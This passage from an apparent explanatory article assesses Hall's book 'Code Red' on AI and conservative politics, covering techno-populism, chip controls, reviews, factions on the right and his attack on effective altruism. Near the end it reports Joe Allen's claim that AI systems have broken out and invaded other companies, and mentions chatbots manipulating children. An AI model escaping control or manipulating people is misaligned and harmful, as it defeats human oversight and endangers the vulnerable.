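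Hall also counts human relationships and faith among the fronts in what he calls a multifront war, and he declined to rank the fronts when Proft asked him to. On relationships, the main concern is AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, including the "AI girlfriends" in the publisher's description. A companion that is always available and requires nothing in return could make real relationships seem like hard work. It could also comfort someone who has nobody else to talk to, so its effect probably depends on whether the user would otherwise have human company.

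The religious argument is the hardest to test, because no measurement of AI's abilities could settle it. It probably overlaps with Hall's earlier warning about transhumanism, which competes with religious ideas about the purpose of human life. Readers who share Hall's beliefs may find the religious argument the most important part of the book.

### What Hall proposes

Hall calls his overall approach "techno-populism", a politics that promotes AI-driven growth while protecting working-class Americans. He sees it in Vice President JD Vance, who worked in venture capital before he entered politics. Vance made a similar case to technology investors in March 2025, when he said he belonged to both the techno-optimist and populist camps.

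The label "techno-populism" describes a coalition more than a policy. Its two halves agree on building data centres and factories in the United States, but they disagree when a company can raise its profits by replacing staff with software. The label doesn't settle that disagreement, so a legislator would still have to choose between, for example, taxing automation, paying for retraining and leaving the company alone.

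Congress could enact several of Hall's other proposals by writing chip controls into statute, requiring a kill switch and human override in the weapons it funds, and restricting domestic surveillance. State legislatures could enact another by putting grammar, logic and rhetoric ahead of AI in public schools. Hall accepts that a private company may build a biased chatbot but objects to federal money going to its maker. Trump's 2025 order on government purchasing already partly addresses this concern.

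The book's other proposals are mainly advice to individuals. Parents can delay their children's use of AI without waiting for a school board, and adults can decide whether to use an AI companion. Churches can address the questions about faith, in which few conservatives would want the government to intervene.

Some of this comes from outside the book. Hall gave his view of the Anthropic contract on the radio, and his list of five action items dates from June 2026, three months after the book came out.

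He told Proft that conservatives should act while Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, because the political pendulum would "swing back hard". The history of chip controls supports his point that policy can change easily. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, its last month in office. The Trump administration said four months later that it would not enforce the system, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it. A statute would be harder to undo, but the controls Hall considers essential still depend largely on Commerce Department rules, which the department loosened in January 2026 and tightened in November.

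## How have reviewers, conservatives and AI researchers responded?

Few people outside Hall's circle have reviewed *Code Red*. The book appears to have had no signed review in the major newspapers, in conservative magazines such as National Review and the Claremont Review of Books, or in Kirkus, which reviews many books for booksellers and libraries before publication. James Pinkerton, a columnist who worked in the Reagan and first Bush White Houses, reviewed it at length for Breitbart, but that is an in-house review with the same weakness as the endorsements from Hall's colleagues. No AI researcher or safety organisation appears to have published a criticism of the book.

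Partisan books often reach readers through talk radio and friendly websites, so a lack of reviews is weak evidence about quality. It also means that interviewers have asked most of the questions Hall has faced.

In *What Do We Win If We Beat China in the AI Race?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from Dangerous Laughter, the host A.J. Rice discussed how unclear it is what a country would win in a race with no finish line. Hall's case for urgency depends on there being something to win or lose. The show notes also mention the day the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wiped $600 billion off Nvidia's value. If a company short of chips can alarm investors that badly, the United States may have to regain its lead every few months, and the safeguards Hall wants would always have to compete with that effort.

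### Three camps on the right

Conservatives were arguing about AI long before the book came out, and many still do so without referring to it. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* sorts the American right into three broad camps and does not mention Hall.

The skeptics come mainly from the religious and populist right. They worry about workers, children and local communities, and about the power of a small technology elite. Their proposals include limiting minors' access to chatbots and restricting data centre construction. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is among the most prominent skeptics, and governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah have voiced similar concerns. Many skeptics draw on Christian social thought, and they welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, the Pope's encyclical on the dangers of AI. They also remember how globalisation closed American factories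 and fear that AI will eliminate other kinds of jobs.

The techno-optimists, or accelerationists, want to build AI as quickly as possible. They expect it to cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and many believe that any hesitation could let China become the dominant power of this century. They favour light regulation and a federal law to stop states from making their own AI rules. This is the smallest camp, but it has the most money and the best access to the White House. Its leading figures include the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar.

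The magazine considers Dean Ball probably the camp's most eloquent spokesman. He has since moved from the administration to OpenAI. Although Ball is an optimist, he also gave the warning about AI at the National Conservatism Conference.

Most elected Republicans fall between the optimists and the skeptics. They generally favour business and oppose regulation, and they usually side with the optimists, but they will make minor concessions. On data centres, for example, they ask companies to pay more for their electricity but do not support the tougher restrictions that skeptics want.

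Hall doesn't fit neatly into any of the three camps. His fears about jobs, children and faith resemble the skeptics', but he also believes in a race with China, which is one of the optimists' main arguments. He is not a typical moderate either, because the magazine describes moderates as poorly informed about AI and short on conviction. He has more in common with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that the magazine says is influential partly because it can address all three groups.

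Supporters of AI disagree about selling advanced chips to China. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, support it, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two think tanks that are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose it. Hall supports export controls, so he is closer to the think tanks than to Sacks on this issue.

The American Conservative says the skeptics lack a clear positive vision. Hall tries to supply one with his techno-populism. It gives Republicans who dislike both Silicon Valley and regulation something to say, but it doesn't give them a way to decide how to vote.

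### Neither "doomers" nor boosters

Hall claims to reject both the "doomers", a dismissive word for people who expect AI to bring catastrophe, and the boosters, who think the country should build AI first and worry about the risks later. Both groups will probably object.

A skeptic could say that Hall concedes too much by accepting the race with China. If falling behind is the worst outcome, any rule that slows American companies looks dangerous, including rules that protect children or workers. The industry already argues this way. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) quotes Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for a pro-AI campaign group with $100 million to spend, asking whether Americans would rather have the United States or China control how the technology affects children, privacy and jobs. In the same article, Michael Toscano of the conservative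 Institute for Family Studies says Trump's AI policy is unpopular because Sacks represents an industry whose interests conflict with those of Trump's voters.

Hall argues that the United States can "beat China without becoming China". This is more convincing for surveillance than for jobs. A government can refuse to spy on its citizens and still win the AI race, but much of the economic gain from AI may come from replacing workers.

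The populist side of Hall's argument seems to have the more enthusiastic audience. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes a 9 September debate between Joe Allen, who used to cover transhumanism for Steve Bannon's podcast, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Allen talked about children "deranged" by technology, schools falling under the control of technology companies and relationships becoming synthetic. All three are close to Hall's themes. Lonsdale compared AI to the railways and the Boeing 747, and blamed some of the hostility to it on Chinese psychological operations. Allen pointed out that this claim rested partly on a social media post about 200 accounts that few people had seen.

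Smith thought Allen dominated the debate. The crowd was on the hard right and had come to hear an argument about populism, so its mood is a poor guide to Republican voters. But Allen's conclusion that the only solution was for the government to step in shows how far some populists will now go. Hall supports government intervention for chips and weapons but is warier of it elsewhere.

An accelerationist would make the opposite complaint, that a book telling conservatives AI is indoctrinating them, taking their jobs and harming their children will probably create support for regulation, whatever its author says about growth. There is evidence in Congress for this worry. Weigel reports that in 2025 every Democratic senator and all but one Republican opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. The idea returned within months and split Republicans. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman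 from Georgia, insisted that states must keep the right to regulate AI.

Hall can reply that Republicans should write rules they can accept before Democrats return to power and write their own. This argument is politically sensible and fits his warning to Proft about the pendulum. But it does not resolve the problem of state laws, which are often the quickest way to protect children from a harmful chatbot and are also what accelerationists most want to prevent.

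### The attack on effective altruism

Hall had already sided with the government in its dispute with Anthropic over the company's military contract. In September 2026 he went further, attacking Anthropic, effective altruism and the idea of international AI governance. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on the risks of AI. Hall gave more interviews in November and December.

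Hall's criticism matched the administration's. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, a Fortune article by Forlini (2026) with Beatrice Nolan, reports that the Department of War had just posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Hegseth had accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had called its ideology "dangerous". The week before the article appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had loudly warned about AI, and Trump had quickly rejected an international slowdown.

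The accelerationists had been making similar charges for at least a year. Fortune (2025) covered Sacks's complaint about a "doomer industrial complex", which he linked to effective altruism. Vlasto likewise accused Alex Bores, a Democratic New York legislator who had proposed AI safety standards, of acting on the movement's behalf. Bores told Weigel that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

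In 2026 the charge reached conservatives. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes the group Humans First, which began as a cross-party campaign and relaunched in the spring as a conservative one led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release.

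Critics on the right noticed that Humans First had grown out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and supporter of effective altruism. Some of Trump's allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", a campaign that looks like a popular movement but serves wealthy backers. Kremer said that Humans First had separated from the centre before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. She said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping people to harm themselves.

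Kremer's reasons are close to Hall's, so effective altruism is an awkward target for Hall. The accusation used to discredit Anthropic in September can as easily be used to discredit a conservative mother who wants limits on chatbots. It has also helped the large technology companies whose power Hall wants to restrain.

The accusation has some basis. Forlini reports that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that 70% of respondents in a 2024 survey of the movement leaned left. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, counted $5.9 billion in spending connected to the movement over six years, according to the Washington Examiner. The group opposes the movement, and its total includes left-of-centre politics and grants to charities as well as lobbying, so it greatly overstates what the movement spent on AI policy. Even an accurate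 total would not show that the warnings are wrong. Hall's argument about bias, which cites donations to Democrats, has the same weakness.

### What effective altruists say they want

Effective altruists describe their aims in less political terms. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 and asked its members to give at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. Some in the movement later adopted "longtermism", which Fortune describes as the idea that preventing disasters on the scale of human extinction should come before short-term causes. The risks that concern them include pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

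According to Forlini, many effective altruists think AI could do enormous good but also has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds a way to keep advanced systems obedient to human instructions and values. They disagree about what to do. Some groups want heavy regulation or a pause in development, while Open Philanthropy has paid for technical safety research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics who attack "effective altruism" as a single programme overlook this disagreement.

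Anthropic plays down its connection to effective altruism. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. This is hard to accept entirely, because her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders and joined Anthropic in January 2025. But a company can employ many effective altruists without the movement controlling it.

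Other critics think the movement's ties to the industry make it too weak. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have become entangled with the AI companies and are too willing to let machines inherit the future. Williams thinks humanists should lead the opposition instead. The administration has noticed the same ties, but it fears that effective altruists will slow AI down.

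Hall and the company he attacks both object to mass surveillance and want people to keep some control over weapons. They disagree mainly over who should set the limits.

### Kill switches without governance bodies

This may explain how Hall can demand kill switches while opposing international governance. The two positions are compatible for American weapons because the US government can require a kill switch without joining any international body. Congress could refuse to pay for an autonomous weapon that lacks one, and the Pentagon could test for it. Hall objected to Anthropic's terms because they put a company above an elected president. An international regulator would raise a similar problem, because American voters could not remove the people who ran it.

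They are much harder to reconcile for everyone else's weapons. Hall argues that autonomous weapons will spread to terrorists and other small groups. An American law requiring kill switches would also not apply to Chinese drones. Holding rivals to the same limits would require an agreement with them and some way to check that they are keeping it.

An agreement would not need a world regulator. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites themselves. Hall could support a similar agreement with China and still reject a standing international authority. Inspection would be harder than counting missiles, though, because an army could remove a software kill switch in an update the day after the inspectors left.

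The debate over AI governance also covers much more than weapons. The letter from Humans First concerns powerful models that companies plan to release, and the slowdown Trump rejected concerned the pace of AI development. A kill switch is of limited use for either, because someone has to notice that a system is misbehaving and shut it down before it does serious damage or spreads to other computers. In Dallas, Allen told the audience that AI systems had already "broken out and invaded other companies".

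Bannon and the other signatories asked Trump for roughly this kind of oversight, in which a national regulator examines models before release. It would not have to give foreigners any power, so Hall's objection to international bodies does not rule it out. If he also opposes national approval, he will need another way to deal with dangerous models, because a kill switch in a weapon does not control a model that a company is about to release.
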